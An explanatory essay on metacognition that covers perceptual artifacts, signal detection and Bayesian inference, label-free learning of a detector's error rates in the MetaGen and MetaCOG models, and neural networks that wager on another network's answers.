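# How a mind can learn a model of itself and use it to tell the world from its own processing

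## The problem: one stream of percepts, two kinds of cause

Metacognition is a mind's capacity to represent, judge or control its own cognitive processes. Part of what a person sees or hears reflects the world, and part comes from the workings of the eye, ear and brain. One use of metacognition is to tell the two apart, which people can often do if they know a little about those workings. Psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers study how people acquire this knowledge and how much of it is true, and some computer scientists have tried to build it into machines.

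A mirage on a hot road is a familiar example. On a sunny afternoon, a driver sees what looks like a pool of water ahead. The air just above the asphalt is much hotter than the air higher up, so light from the sky bends and reaches the driver's eyes from the direction of the road, as it would if a puddle had reflected it. A camera would record the same bright patch, but the driver's visual system interprets it as water. Most drivers know there is no water and do not brake, but the patch still looks like a pool to them.

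### Percepts, artifacts and two levels

A *representation* is a state that stands for something, as the driver's visual state stands for a stretch of road. It is *veridical* if it matches what it stands for. A *percept* is a perceptual system's conclusion about what is there, which in the driver's case is water. An *artifact* is a feature of a representation that comes from the processing and not from the thing represented. The water the driver sees is an artifact, and machines produce artifacts too. Berke, Belledonne and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *Learning a metacognition for object perception*, imagine a recognition system that watches a video of a motorcyclist and, in a few frames, detects a car that was never there. The system then has to work out which of its percepts are "merely artifacts of its own processing".

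*First-order* states are about the world, such as "there is water on the road", and *second-order* states are about first-order states, such as "my eyes are playing that trick again". Plain uncertainty about the world is first-order, though it is easy to mistake for second-order doubt. A person who takes off their glasses sees a blurred sign and becomes unsure what is on it, and that uncertainty is part of vision itself. Berke, Azerbayev and colleagues (2021), in *MetaCOG*, contrast it with the doubt people have about a mirage, when they question whether to believe what they see. Fleming (2023), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, distinguishes uncertainty about the world, such as the tilt of a line, from uncertainty about oneself, such as whether one's own judgement of the tilt is right. At the optician's, the same kind of blur calls for metacognition, because the patient has to judge that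 it comes from their eyes and not from the letters.

In this literature, *confidence* is a person's estimate of the probability that their own decision or percept is correct. People have good *metacognitive sensitivity* if their confidence is high when they are right and low when they are wrong.

The child psychologist John Flavell coined the word metacognition in the 1970s, and the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens later developed the version of the idea that most researchers still use. In their scheme, as described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an *object level* does the seeing, remembering or reasoning, and a *meta level* contains a model of the object level. *Monitoring* is the flow of information up from the object level, and *control* is the flow of commands back down. In the driver's case, the object level produces a percept of water, monitoring registers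 that the percept is of a distant shiny patch on hot asphalt, and the meta level can send back a command to keep looking until the car is nearer.

The model inside the meta level is a *self-model*, a representation of how one's own perception or thinking works. Its owner may not be able to put it into words. Monitoring sometimes relies on explicit beliefs and sometimes on feelings, such as having a name on the tip of one's tongue. Researchers still disagree about whether the feelings alone should count as metacognition. A self-model can also be wrong. Fleming reviews experiments in which people felt surer of remembering a word when they had seen it in larger print, although the larger print did not improve their memory.

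### Where artifacts come from

The mirage is only one kind of artifact. It helps to sort artifacts by their origin and by whether they change from moment to moment or stay constant, because changing and constant artifacts have to be detected in different ways.

Random noise is the simplest kind. Gustav Fechner, a founder of experimental psychology, proposed in 1860 that a sensation is a noisy measurement. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, illustrates the idea with two weights of 18 and 20 grams. A person who compares them repeatedly will sometimes feel the lighter one as heavier. Wixted insists that the lighter weight really does feel heavier on those trials, because of noise in the nervous system, and that the person isn't guessing. But noise changes from one trial to the next, so it can be detected by comparing the same two weights many times and seeing that the results don't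 all agree.

Systematic bias produces the classic illusions. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two lines of equal length look unequal because one ends in arrowheads and the other in forked tails. Looking again doesn't help, because every look gives the same wrong answer. Exposing the error takes a different kind of look, such as measuring with a ruler or changing position. A driver who sees a pool of water on the road ahead can notice that it retreats as the car approaches, which a real puddle would not do. Even then, the percept usually doesn't change. Some theorists have concluded that belief cannot affect perception at all. *Cognitive Penetration and Predictive Coding* reasonably rejects this inference, because a few percepts that resist belief do not show that all of them do. The illusions show only that a person can know a percept is an artifact and still have it.

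Researchers disagree about whether illusions are errors. *Mishaps, errors, and cognitive experiences* describes one tradition that treats them as errors arising from the cues and assumptions the visual system relies on, and another that treats them as mishaps of the laboratory, where visual information is unnaturally poor. Zavagno (2023), in *Illusion as a Cognitive Clash Rooted in Perception*, prefers to call an illusion a clash between what people perceive and what they believe they ought to perceive, given what they know about the object. On this account, experiencing an illusion as an illusion requires some second-order thought.

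A stranger case is detail that the visual system fills in. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it, because that area has no light receptors. *Understanding human perception by human-made illusions* describes a way to find one's own. The reader draws an X with a black disc some way to its right, closes the left eye, fixes the right eye on the X from about 40 centimetres, and moves their head slightly until the disc vanishes. The visual system completes the region from its surroundings, so the reader sees no hole where the disc was, and stripes, for example, appear to run straight across it.

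Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues (2017), in *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones*, tested whether people discount detail that the brain fills in. They showed volunteers two striped patches and asked which was continuous, meaning free of a small inset of stripes at right angles to the rest. When the inset was in plain view, volunteers chose correctly 98.8% of the time. In other trials, one patch lay partly in the blind spot and both looked continuous. Only the patch in the blind spot could have been hiding an inset, so the other was the safer choice. Yet the 24 volunteers showed a preference of about 15% for the filled-in patch. In a follow-up experiment, there was a smaller bias, of about 7%, at a place above the blind spot on the same side of the visual field, so part of the effect is unrelated to filling-in. The bias was still reliably stronger in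 the blind spot.

The centre of the retina has a comparable gap at night, because it has no rods, the receptors that work in dim light. Men and Schütz (2026), in *Filling-in of the foveal rod scotoma and confidence preference for central vision*, asked volunteers to judge whether striped discs were continuous. In dim light, they were right about 90% of the time when the disc was off to the side, but close to chance when they looked straight at it. They still trusted what they saw at the centre more than what they saw to the side. That would be a good rule by day, when people see very well at the centre. It looks as if the volunteers carried this part of their self-model over into dim light, where it fails.

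People don't trust all completion this much. In *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects*, Baykan, Mamassian and Schütz (2026) placed the gap in the picture, for example by covering the middle of a line with a disc. People completed the line, but their confidence in their judgements about it was about as low as for a line with a plain break. The researchers suggest that confidence differs because people can see this kind of gap. They can't see the gaps that come from their own eyes. Those gaps also stay at the same place on the retina, so they move with the gaze, and a second look through the same part of the same eye reveals nothing. The other eye can show what the blind spot hides, because its own blind spot falls on a different part of the scene. But both eyes have the night-time gap at the centre in the same place, so a person has to look slightly to one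 side to see what it hides.

The last group is signals that the mind generates by itself, in imagery, dreams and hallucinations. A dreamer usually takes the dream for reality, but *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* points to cases where a person perceives something without believing it is real. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome, who have impaired sight, generally understand that their hallucinations are unreal, and in lucid dreams the scene still feels real to a person who knows they are dreaming. The contents of such episodes change all the time, but a person's tendency to have them may last, so a self-model has to capture the tendency. Psychologists use the term *reality monitoring* for judging whether a signal or a memory came from the world or from one's own mind.

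### Working backwards from percept to cause

In the 1860s the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that the brain perceives by what he called unconscious inference. *Towards a Computational Model of Reality* explains this as the brain using an internal model of the world to work backwards from observations to their causes. Bayes' rule makes the idea precise. The *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before the data come in, and the *likelihood* is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The *posterior*, which is the probability of the hypothesis once the data are in, is proportional to the likelihood times the prior.

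The driver can serve again, with invented numbers. Suppose that on hot dry days there is water on the road 2% of the time. When there is water, the driver sees a shiny patch 90% of the time. When there is none, the driver sees one 30% of the time anyway. Then:

P(water | patch) = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.3) ≈ 0.06

The driver should be about 94% sure that the road is dry. Suppose a newcomer to hot countries has the same prior and sees the same patch, but believes that patches appear on dry roads only 1% of the time. Replacing 0.3 with 0.01 raises the posterior probability that the road is wet to about 65%, so the newcomer brakes. The two drivers differ only in their beliefs about how their percepts come about.

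Together the two likelihoods make up a small *generative model*, a model of how hidden causes produce the data. Run forwards, from road to percept, it gives the chance of a patch on a wet or a dry road; Bayes' rule runs it backwards. It is also a rudimentary self-model. The chance of seeing no patch when there is water, 10% here, is the *miss rate*, and the chance of seeing one on a dry road is the *false-detection rate*. (Strictly the numbers cover the bent light as well as the eye and brain, since the driver has only the end product to go on.)

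Signal detection theory supplies the usual picture of where the two rates come from. Imagine a scale of evidence inside the observer, from weak to strong. When the thing in question is absent, noise still produces some evidence, and over many occasions the amounts form a bell curve. When the thing is present, the curve sits further towards the strong end. The curves overlap, so a middling amount of evidence could have come from either. The observer therefore needs a *criterion*, a level of evidence above which to answer yes. Misses are the part of the "present" curve that falls below the criterion, and false detections, or false alarms, are the part of the "absent" curve that lies above it. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations:

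d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is one minus the miss rate, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations.

An example from Wixted shows why the distinction matters. Two people study 25 faces and later have to pick them out from among 25 new ones. The first accepts 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new. The second accepts 98% of the old faces and half of the new. The first person's memory looks better by percent correct, 84 to 74, but d′ is about 2 for both, and they differ only in their criterion. An observer can always reduce false detections by raising the criterion, but this increases misses, and only better evidence can lower both rates.

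The picture suits noise best, because noise spreads the curves out. When an inset is hidden in the blind spot, the two curves coincide, so d′ is zero, and the viewer sees unbroken stripes no matter how many times they look.

### No label and no outside view

All of this takes the error rates as given, without explaining how a mind could get them. Berke and colleagues treat human vision as a black box, meaning that people receive its results but have no access to the computations behind them. They point out that a mind that knew the true contents of the scene could find its error rates by counting. But a mind has only its percepts, which aren't labeled with their causes.

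Percepts sometimes carry clues to their cause. In the sound-induced flash illusion, a single flash accompanied by two beeps looks like two flashes, and *Metacognitive awareness in the sound-induced flash illusion* cites research in which observers could tell the illusory flashes from the real ones. But even when two percepts feel different, the observer still has to learn which feeling goes with which cause.

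The driver can stop the car and walk up to the puddle, which is a good check in practice. But this only provides more percepts, from closer up and from other senses, with error rates of their own, so the driver still can't compare a percept with the road itself.

Suppose the driver sees a patch on 30 of 100 drives and never stops to check. Perhaps the road was wet on just those 30 drives and the driver's vision is perfect. Perhaps it was never wet, and the false-detection rate is 30%. Or perhaps it was wet on 20 drives, and the driver missed the patch on 2 of those and saw one on 12 of the 80 dry drives, a false-detection rate of 15%. All three possibilities would produce 30 sightings, and no number of further drives of the same sort would help to choose between them. Statisticians would say that the error rates are not *identifiable* from these data.

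A mind has to estimate its error rates and the state of the world together, because each estimate depends on the other. It needs some further assumption to estimate either. The MetaCOG model, for example, assumes that objects stay in place while the viewer moves around them.

How a mind learns such estimates without being given the right answers, how accurate they are, and what it does with them are separate questions. People who expect to remember large print better have a false rule about their own memory. The blind spot shows that information about an artifact can also exist and go unused. In earlier work, Ehinger and colleagues had found brain responses that differed between filled-in and directly seen content, yet their volunteers chose as though the filled-in patch were more reliable. Even the list of possible uses is unsettled. A self-model might correct a percept, lower confidence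 in it, or prompt a second look, and some theorists hold that this sort of monitoring is what makes a percept conscious.

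## Learning one's own error rates without a teacher

A mind that has only its own percepts can estimate its error rates by looking at the same things more than once, even though it can't count its individual errors. Suppose a person in a doorway sees a potted plant in the far corner of a room, walks over to the window, and from there sees no plant in that corner. One of the two percepts is wrong, because plants don't vanish in the time it takes to cross a room, but the person can't yet tell which. Over many rooms, the pattern of such disagreements is enough to estimate how often the person misses plants and how often they see plants that aren't there.

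The psychologist Marlene Berke and her colleagues have built two computer models that learn in this way. The simpler one, MetaGen, dates from 2020. MetaCOG, published in its final form in 2024, also represents objects' positions in space and works with real vision software. Each model takes its input from an *object detector*, a program that takes an image and returns a list of the objects it finds. The detector stands in for the visual system. The models receive only its lists and have no access to its inner workings, the images or the true contents of the room.

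Instead of feedback, Berke and colleagues give the models an assumption called *object permanence*, that objects go on existing whether or not anyone sees them. They take it from research on infants, who seem to start life with "core knowledge" of how physical things behave. The models use a strict version, in which the set of objects in a room doesn't change while the camera is there. So if an object is in view throughout and the detector reports it in only some of the images, the detector has made an error.

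### Five views of a room

For each category of object, MetaGen estimates the detector's miss rate and its false-detection rate. It represents a scene as a list of the categories present, without positions. Berke and colleagues explain the inference with three views of a scene of simple shapes. The detector reports a cone and a cylinder in the first view, a cone, a cylinder and a sphere in the second, and only a cone in the third. A good explanation is that the scene contained a cone and a cylinder, that the sphere was a false detection, and that the detector missed the cylinder once. This explanation also changes the self-model, raising the estimated false-detection rate for spheres and the estimated miss rate for cylinders, and lowering the estimated miss rate for cones. The estimated false-detection rate for cubes also falls, because the detector never reported one.

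MetaGen doesn't settle the scene first and the error rates afterwards. It weighs combinations of the two by Bayes' rule. If V stands for the error rates, W for the contents of the scenes and D for the detections, then:

P(V, W | D) ∝ P(V) × ∏ P(Dₜ | Wₜ, V) P(Wₜ)

The symbol ∏ means that the terms after it are multiplied together over all the scenes, numbered by t. P(V) is the prior for the error rates, and P(Wₜ) is the prior for what scene t contains. P(Dₜ | Wₜ, V) is the probability that a detector with error rates V would produce the detections Dₜ from scene t. The same V is used for every scene because one detector processes them all, so each scene affects how the others are interpreted.

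An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the self-model. A detector reports a plant in one of five views of a room. Half of all rooms contain a plant, and when there is none, the detector reports one anyway in 10% of views. Suppose first that its detection rate, which is one minus the miss rate, is 0.8. The chance of exactly one report in five views is then:

- with a plant in the room: 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.006
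- with no plant in the room: 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.328

The probability that the plant is there is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.328), or about 2%, because a detector this good would hardly ever miss a real plant in four of five views. If the detection rate is only 0.3, the chance of one report with a plant in the room becomes 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.360, and the probability that the plant is there, given the same detections, rises to about 52%. A majority rule, which accepts whatever appears in more than half of the views, would reject the plant in both cases, even though with the weaker detector the plant is slightly more likely than not to be real.

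It takes reports from more than one room to work out which detection rate is right. If the rate is 0.8, about 37% of all rooms should produce four or five reports of a plant in five views. If it's 0.3, fewer than 2% should. Someone who looked at the tallies from a few dozen rooms could easily tell the two detectors apart, without ever learning whether any particular room had a plant.

There are too many combinations of error rates and scenes to check them all, so MetaGen approximates the answer with a *particle filter*. The program holds 100 guesses, or particles, each with a set of error rates and the contents of the scenes. When the detections from a new scene arrive, the program gives more weight to the guesses that made them likely and tends to drop the others. It also tries small random changes to the error rates in each guess, and accepts or rejects each change according to how well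 the result fits. Without this step, the surviving guesses would soon be nearly identical.

### Why it takes at least three views

The driver who saw a patch of water on 30 of 100 drives had only one look per drive, too few to determine the error rates. Statisticians have worked out how many looks are needed.

The three unknowns for the plant are the share of rooms that contain one, the detection rate and the false-detection rate. The number of reports from a room follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a few tosses of a biased coin, and the bias depends on whether the room contains a plant. An observer who doesn't know which rooms have plants sees a mixture of the two distributions. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) explains why two views of each room aren't enough to separate them. Two views can give zero, one or two reports, and because the frequencies of these outcomes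 must add up to one, they supply only two independent equations for three unknowns.

Two views can't distinguish between the following hypotheses. Under hypothesis A, half of the rooms have a plant, the detection rate is 0.5 and the false-detection rate is 0.1. Under hypothesis B, a fifth of the rooms have a plant, the detection rate is 0.7 and the false-detection rate is 0.2. The table gives the expected number of rooms out of 1,000.

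| Reports of a plant | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| None in two views | 530 | 530 |
| One in two views | 340 | 340 |
| Two in two views | 130 | 130 |
| None in three views | 427 | 415 |
| One in three views | 309 | 345 |
| Two in three views | 201 | 165 |
| Three in three views | 63 | 75 |

The hypotheses predict exactly the same results with two views per room, however many rooms are observed, but differ with three. The general rule, which *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) attributes to a 1964 paper by Blischke, is that 2m − 1 observations per group are necessary and sufficient to identify a mixture of m binomials. A plant is either present or absent, so m is 2 and the minimum is three views. This minimum assumes unlimited rooms. The differences in the table are small, so an observer with three views per room would need several hundred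 rooms to be fairly sure of A over B. More views per room would reduce that number.

One ambiguity remains however much data there is. If the rooms with and without a plant are swapped in hypothesis A, the detector reports a plant in 10% of views when there is one and in 50% of views when there isn't, but every number in the column for A stays the same. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which applies the theorem to repeated yes-or-no judgements by language models, resolves the ambiguity by requiring the miss rate and the false-detection rate to add up to less than one. This amounts to assuming that the detector is more likely to report a thing when it is there than when it isn't.

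Berke and colleagues don't discuss this theorem, but it applies to MetaGen, which has a mixture of this kind for each category. MetaGen breaks the tie with its prior rather than a strict rule. The prior puts the average error rate at about 17% and gives any single rate only a 0.5% chance of exceeding one half. If the argument is right, a mind can't learn from such tallies alone that its percepts indicate the presence of their objects rather than their absence, so it has to assume this from the start.

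Given that presumption and enough views, the learning works well in simulation. Berke and colleagues created 35,000 artificial visual systems with randomly chosen error rates and had each one process 75 scenes, with 5 to 15 views per scene. The typical error in MetaGen's estimates of these rates fell from about 10 percentage points at the start to about 4 for false detections and 6 for misses after 40 scenes. Misses were probably harder to learn because a detector can miss an object only when it is present, and each category was present in only about a third of the scenes.

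MetaGen then used its final estimates to reinterpret the scenes and got the complete list of objects right in 85.6% of them. The majority rule did so in 80.3%, and even a version whose cut-off the researchers had tuned using the true answers did so in only 83.1%. The gap was much wider where about a third of the detector's individual verdicts were wrong, with MetaGen getting 58.9% of the scenes right and the majority rule 19.2%. To do this, MetaGen must sometimes have rejected objects that the detector reported in most views and accepted others reported in only a few. In one simulation, the detector reported spheres and blocks so often that the majority rule put them in nearly every scene. MetaGen removed most of these, but also a few real objects.

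### Errors that repeat from every angle

The theorem assumes that the views are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in the next more likely. The researchers built the simulated detectors to meet this condition, but real errors often aren't independent.

Suppose a detector mistakes a certain style of coat stand for a plant from every angle, and one plantless room in ten contains such a stand. The false-detection rate, averaged over the plantless rooms, is still 10% per view. But five false reports in five views now occur in one plantless room out of ten, whereas they would occur in one out of 100,000 if the errors were independent. If the detection rate is 0.8 and half of all rooms contain plants, the probability of a plant after five reports in five views is about 77%. A model that assumes independence would put it above 99.99%. It would also count every coat stand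 as a plant, and so estimate a false-detection rate near zero. Berke and colleagues did not run this test, but the result follows from how the model works. People have the same difficulty with the Müller-Lyer figure.

Some artifacts appear in every view but can still be detected because they move with the sensor. After a camera flash, a person sees a dark patch wherever they look. The patch slides along the wall when their eyes move, whereas a stain on the wall would stay in place. A smear on a camera lens likewise affects the same part of every image, and an object in the room could appear there from every position only if it moved with the camera. Moving around doesn't reveal that the coat stand has been mistaken for a plant, because the coat stand stays where it is.

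MetaGen can't use any of this, because its scenes are lists without positions. MetaCOG has the positions.

### How MetaCOG adds space

In MetaCOG, each object has a category and three coordinates for its position in the room. Each detection is a category label and a point in a flat image. The model receives the camera's position and direction for each image, so it can calculate where an object at a given place should appear. Berke and colleagues add two constraints to object permanence: objects stay still, and no two can occupy the same space. A chair behind the camera produces no detection, but the model doesn't count this as a miss. MetaCOG therefore distinguishes objects the detector missed from objects that were out of view. MetaGen doesn't need this distinction because it assumes that everything is always in view.

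The self-model again has two numbers per category, but they now describe counts, since a detector can report two chairs that aren't there or mistake one chair for two. The number of false detections of a category in one image follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for independent events that occur at a steady average rate. If the average is λ, the chance of k false detections is:

P(k false detections) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

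The number of times the detector reports an object that really is in view follows a geometric distribution with detection rate p:

P(k detections of one object) = (1 − p) pᵏ

Setting k to zero gives the miss rate, 1 − p.

MetaCOG starts with weak priors for both numbers. The prior for λ is a Gamma distribution with an average of one false detection per category per image, and the prior for p is a Beta distribution that is flat between 0 and 1. Both are convenient because updating them takes only addition. After each room, MetaCOG projects the objects it has inferred onto the images and pairs each detection with the nearest object of the same category within 200 pixels. It counts leftover objects as misses and leftover detections as false. If it counts two false chair detections in 20 images, the standard rule lowers the average for λ from 1 to (1 + 2) / (1 + 20), or about 0.14.

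The equation is almost the same as for MetaGen:

P(V, W | D) ∝ ∏ P(Dₜ | Wₜ, Vₜ) P(Vₜ) P(Wₜ)

The error rates now have a subscript, because a detector may do better in some rooms than in others. Each room's estimate serves as the starting point for the next. (The full version also conditions on the camera's path.)

MetaCOG also uses a particle filter, with 100 guesses about the room and the detector. For every room, it tries 200 changes to each guess, each of which adds, removes or moves an object or alters the error rates. It uses its current self-model to choose which changes to try, so if the estimated false-detection rates are high enough to explain all the detections in a room, it seldom tries adding another object. After the last room, it averages the error rates over the guesses and can use the result to interpret new rooms or reinterpret old ones.

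Camera positions probably also help with the ambiguity between "present" and "absent". Unlike random false detections, detections of a real plant converge on one spot in the room when traced back from several camera positions. This is an inference from the model's design that Berke and colleagues don't make.

### Tests on three detectors

Berke and colleagues paired MetaCOG with three pre-trained neural networks for object detection (RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and DETR). They used simulation software to render 100 arrangements of a room, each with up to three objects from five categories: potted plants, chairs, bowls, televisions and umbrellas. For each arrangement, a virtual camera recorded a 20-image video along a path around the room. They trained MetaCOG on the networks' detections in 50 of these videos and tested it on the other 50, without ever giving it the correct labels.

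The inferred error rates correlated with the true ones at r = 0.878 across the three detectors. Learning was quick, with the average squared error falling by 94.9% over the first 20 videos and by 96.1% over all 50.

The researchers scored the objects themselves by dividing the number of correct detections in an image by the number of distinct objects that the system reported or the image contained. For example, reporting two chairs and a bowl when there is one chair and one bowl scores two thirds. They also ran a version of MetaCOG with learning disabled, which kept the objects, positions and permanence but fixed the error rates at the averages of the priors. Comparing this version with the full one separates the benefit of learning a self-model from the benefit of knowing about objects.

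| Detector | Detector alone | MetaCOG without learning | MetaCOG |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| DETR | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

RetinaNet provides the clearest evidence for learning. Object knowledge alone barely improved its accuracy, but adding the learned error rates improved it a great deal.

With Faster R-CNN, the version without learning did worse than the detector on its own. Its assumed rate was one false detection per category per image, but the true rate was below 0.05 for every category, so it rejected many objects that were really there. Berke and colleagues conclude that a misleading self-model may sometimes be worse than none. The full model did better than the detector by 0.07, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly.

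MetaCOG doubled DETR's accuracy, but so did the version without learning, whose fixed error rates happened to be close to DETR's real ones. DETR's accuracy also started low partly because of how the researchers selected its detections. Users of a detector normally discard detections below some confidence level, which they choose using labelled images. The researchers wanted to do without labels, so they kept the five most confident detections in each image. RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN rarely produced more than five, but DETR often did, and many of the five were wrong. MetaCOG also learned DETR's error rates poorly. It estimated that DETR produced 0.25 false umbrellas per image, when the real figure was 0.79. An underestimate like this would be expected if some of the false umbrellas kept appearing in the same place, but the paper doesn't report whether they did.

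Faster R-CNN was also the detector for a harder set of scenes, with five different rooms and up to six objects. It scored 0.57 on its own and 0.60 with MetaCOG, a difference well within the margin of error. MetaCOG without learning scored 0.46. So in these rooms a learned self-model was much better than an unlearned one, but it is uncertain whether it was better than none.

The researchers then used the self-model to improve the detector itself. They projected the objects that MetaCOG had inferred back onto the 1,000 training images and retrained Faster R-CNN on them as if they were correct labels. Its test accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, and MetaCOG reached 0.85 when run on the retrained network's detections. The retrained network was more accurate than its training labels, which had scored 0.79. This can happen when the errors in the labels are scattered enough for a network to average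 them out. But the network may also have learned to recognise particular objects, because the researchers used one 3D model for each category, so the test videos showed the same chair and the same umbrella as the training videos, in the same room. The experiment can't show how much of the gain would carry over to other objects.

Three detectors are a small sample, so Berke and colleagues also simulated 40,000 more, using a simplified MetaCOG without positions. The model's final estimates of the error rates were typically off by about 4 percentage points. Its accuracy on the contents of the scenes rose from 88.8% to 93.6% over the first 40 scenes, while the version without learning averaged 91.2%. (MetaGen's 85.6% comes from a stricter measure, which gives no credit for a partly correct list.) Learning made little difference for detectors that were seldom wrong and helped most, by 21.8%, for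 those that were wrong about 42% of the time.

These simulations favor the model in two ways. The researchers drew the detectors' error rates from the same distribution that the model used as its prior, and they made the errors independent from view to view. The simulations show that the method can cope with a wide range of error rates, but they don't test it on errors like the coat stand.

### What the models have to know already

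Real detectors broke some of the model's assumptions. In Berke and colleagues' rendered rooms, the false detections did not follow a Poisson distribution for any of the three networks. The geometric distribution also failed for every category and every network, which isn't surprising. Under the formula above, a detector that finds a chair 80% of the time should report it at least twice on 80% of those occasions, but the researchers had run a standard filter on two of the networks to remove such duplicates. They take the good results as a sign that a self-model can be useful even when its form is wrong, which seems fair for RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN.

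The model also needs to know the camera's position and direction for every image, and when one room ends and another begins. A robot might have this information, but a person would have to estimate it from signals about their own eye and head movements, which also have errors. Berke and colleagues note that software can infer a camera's path from its images, but they didn't combine that problem with learning error rates.

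The researchers built knowledge about objects into MetaCOG, including a rule that objects stay still, and the model never revises it. If a cat walked across one of the rooms, MetaCOG could not represent its movement. It would have to explain the sightings as several cats that the detector kept missing, or as false detections, and either explanation would distort the self-model. The researchers suggest replacing the rule with one that objects move along smooth paths. This would handle the cat, but a learner that attributes every apparent violation of a rule to its detector will still learn something false about itself if the rule is wrong.

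MetaCOG's error rates are coarse. It can learn that a detector often reports umbrellas that aren't there, but its self-model doesn't include the circumstances, such as poor light or long distance. The driver on the hot road knows more specifically that patches of water are suspect when they appear far ahead on sunny days. A model could in principle learn separate rates for separate conditions, but it would need more scenes for each.

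These results don't establish that people learn about their vision in the same way. Berke and colleagues say that MetaGen is not meant as a model of human metacognition, and they tested neither program against human behaviour. The programs show that a learner with a few assumptions about objects can learn its own error rates without feedback. Experiments are needed to find out what people believe about their own vision.

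The models also leave a lot of information unused. Object detectors attach a confidence score to each detection, but MetaCOG uses the scores only to pick the top five detections, and it uses none of the detector network's internal activity. Other researchers have trained a second network on the internal activity of the first.

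## Training a second system to judge the first

MetaCOG uses only the lists of objects that a detector outputs. A second network that reads the first network's internal activity has more information, because two internal states that lead to the same answer may still differ in ways that show which case is more likely to be an error. To learn what those differences mean, the second network needs some sign during training of when the first made a mistake. The designs differ mainly in where they get this sign.

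### Betting on the first network's answers

In *Know thyself*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) trained second networks to bet on whether a first network's answers were right. They simulated three experiments by Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007), in which people placed a high or low wager on each of their decisions. A good bet is high on a right answer or low on a wrong one. People who answer well but bet badly seem to have knowledge they don't know they have.

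One experiment tested a man known as GY, who has blindsight. He could often locate a stimulus in the blind part of his visual field without being aware of seeing it. In another experiment, volunteers memorised strings of letters such as TSXVPP, unaware that the strings followed a set of rules, and then had to sort new strings by whether they followed the rules.

For both tasks, the first network is an *autoassociator*, which learns to reproduce its input as its output. A layer of comparator units subtracts the output from the input, unit by unit. If the input is (1, 0, 0) and the output is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the comparators hold (0.3, −0.2, −0.1). Two betting units, one for a high bet and one for a low bet, each take a weighted sum of these differences, and the network places the bet of the more active unit.

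The weights of the betting units need training, unlike the subtraction. Pasquali and colleagues trained them in a pre-training phase by supplying the right bets. For the letter strings, they pre-trained on random patterns, half of which the first network had a chance to learn. The right bet was high whenever the first network's output matched its input. They then reset the first network, froze the betting weights and taught the first network the strings. The betting network therefore had no training on letter strings, just as people can bet on a new task without first learning how.

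The researchers imitated low awareness by adding noise to the blindsight inputs and shortening the training on letter strings. The table gives the results for GY, the volunteers and the networks, with 15 networks per task or condition.

| Condition | People: right answers | People: good bets | Networks: right answers | Networks: good bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindsight, faint stimulus | 74% | 32% | 78.5% | 48.5% |
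| Blindsight, clear stimulus | 90% | 80% | 80% | 66% |
| Letter strings, rules unknown | 80.5% | 49% | 72% | 56% |
| Letter strings, rules known | 73% | 73% | 98% | 65% |

Pasquali and colleagues consider this a good fit. The networks reproduce the direction of the effect, with more good bets in the aware conditions, but its size is often far off. In the last row, the networks could have made 98% good bets by always betting high. They bet high on only 64% of trials, perhaps because the frozen weights still suited the pre-training, in which the first network was wrong much more often.

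Like percent correct in the face-recognition example, the share of good bets also mixes sensitivity with the criterion. With faint stimuli, the networks bet high after 37% of their right answers and 9% of their wrong ones. With clear stimuli, the figures were 63% and 22.5%. These percentages give a d′ of about 1.0 for faint stimuli and 1.1 for clear ones. So the bets separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well when the stimuli were faint, and the networks mainly had a stricter criterion for betting high. *Higher order thoughts in action* (Timmermans, Schilbach and colleagues, 2012) reached the same conclusion from a fuller analysis of the simulation.

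GY's own bets differed from the networks' bets. With faint stimuli he bet high after 16% of right answers and 23% of wrong ones, so his bets did not separate the two. Timmermans and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch, but they cite later work by Overgaard and colleagues suggesting that an all-or-nothing bet is too crude a measure. When patients could use a graded scale, their answers showed that they had kept their sensitivity and were very cautious, as the networks were.

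Timmermans and colleagues also tested the letter-string networks after every block of training. The bets improved along with the answers, although the betting weights never changed. So someone's confidence can become more accurate because their first-order knowledge has improved, even if their ability to judge that knowledge hasn't changed.

They see an advantage in comparators that hold the error as a pattern, with a separate value for each unit, because a single total would discard information. They use this idea to explain an odd finding by Scott and colleagues, whose volunteers sorted strings no better than chance but were more confident when they were right. If right and wrong answers leave different patterns of error, a second network could detect the difference even when the first network doesn't use it to choose its answers.

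The comparators' main limitation is that they check whether the first network reproduced its input, not whether the input matched the world. More training would not remove this limitation. If a camera adds the same false detail to every image, the first network will learn to reproduce the detail, the comparators will register a match, and the bet will be high.

Pasquali and colleagues designed their third experiment differently, around the Iowa Gambling task, in which a player repeatedly picks a card from one of four decks, some of which lose money in the long run. The first network chooses the deck. The second reads the first network's *hidden units*, the layer between its input and output, and places a bet before the card is turned over. A win or a loss then shows what the bet should have been, so both networks learn throughout the game. When the researchers gave the second network a low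 learning rate, it began betting well some time after the first began choosing good decks, a delay also seen in Persaud and colleagues' volunteers. With a high learning rate, the delay was short, as it was in volunteers whom the experimenters regularly questioned about their strategy.

Here the feedback comes from the world, but it depends on the card drawn rather than the quality of the choice. A good deck sometimes produces a losing card, and the second network then learns to bet lower on a sensible choice. Pasquali and colleagues say that their second network doesn't represent the accuracy of the first network's knowledge.

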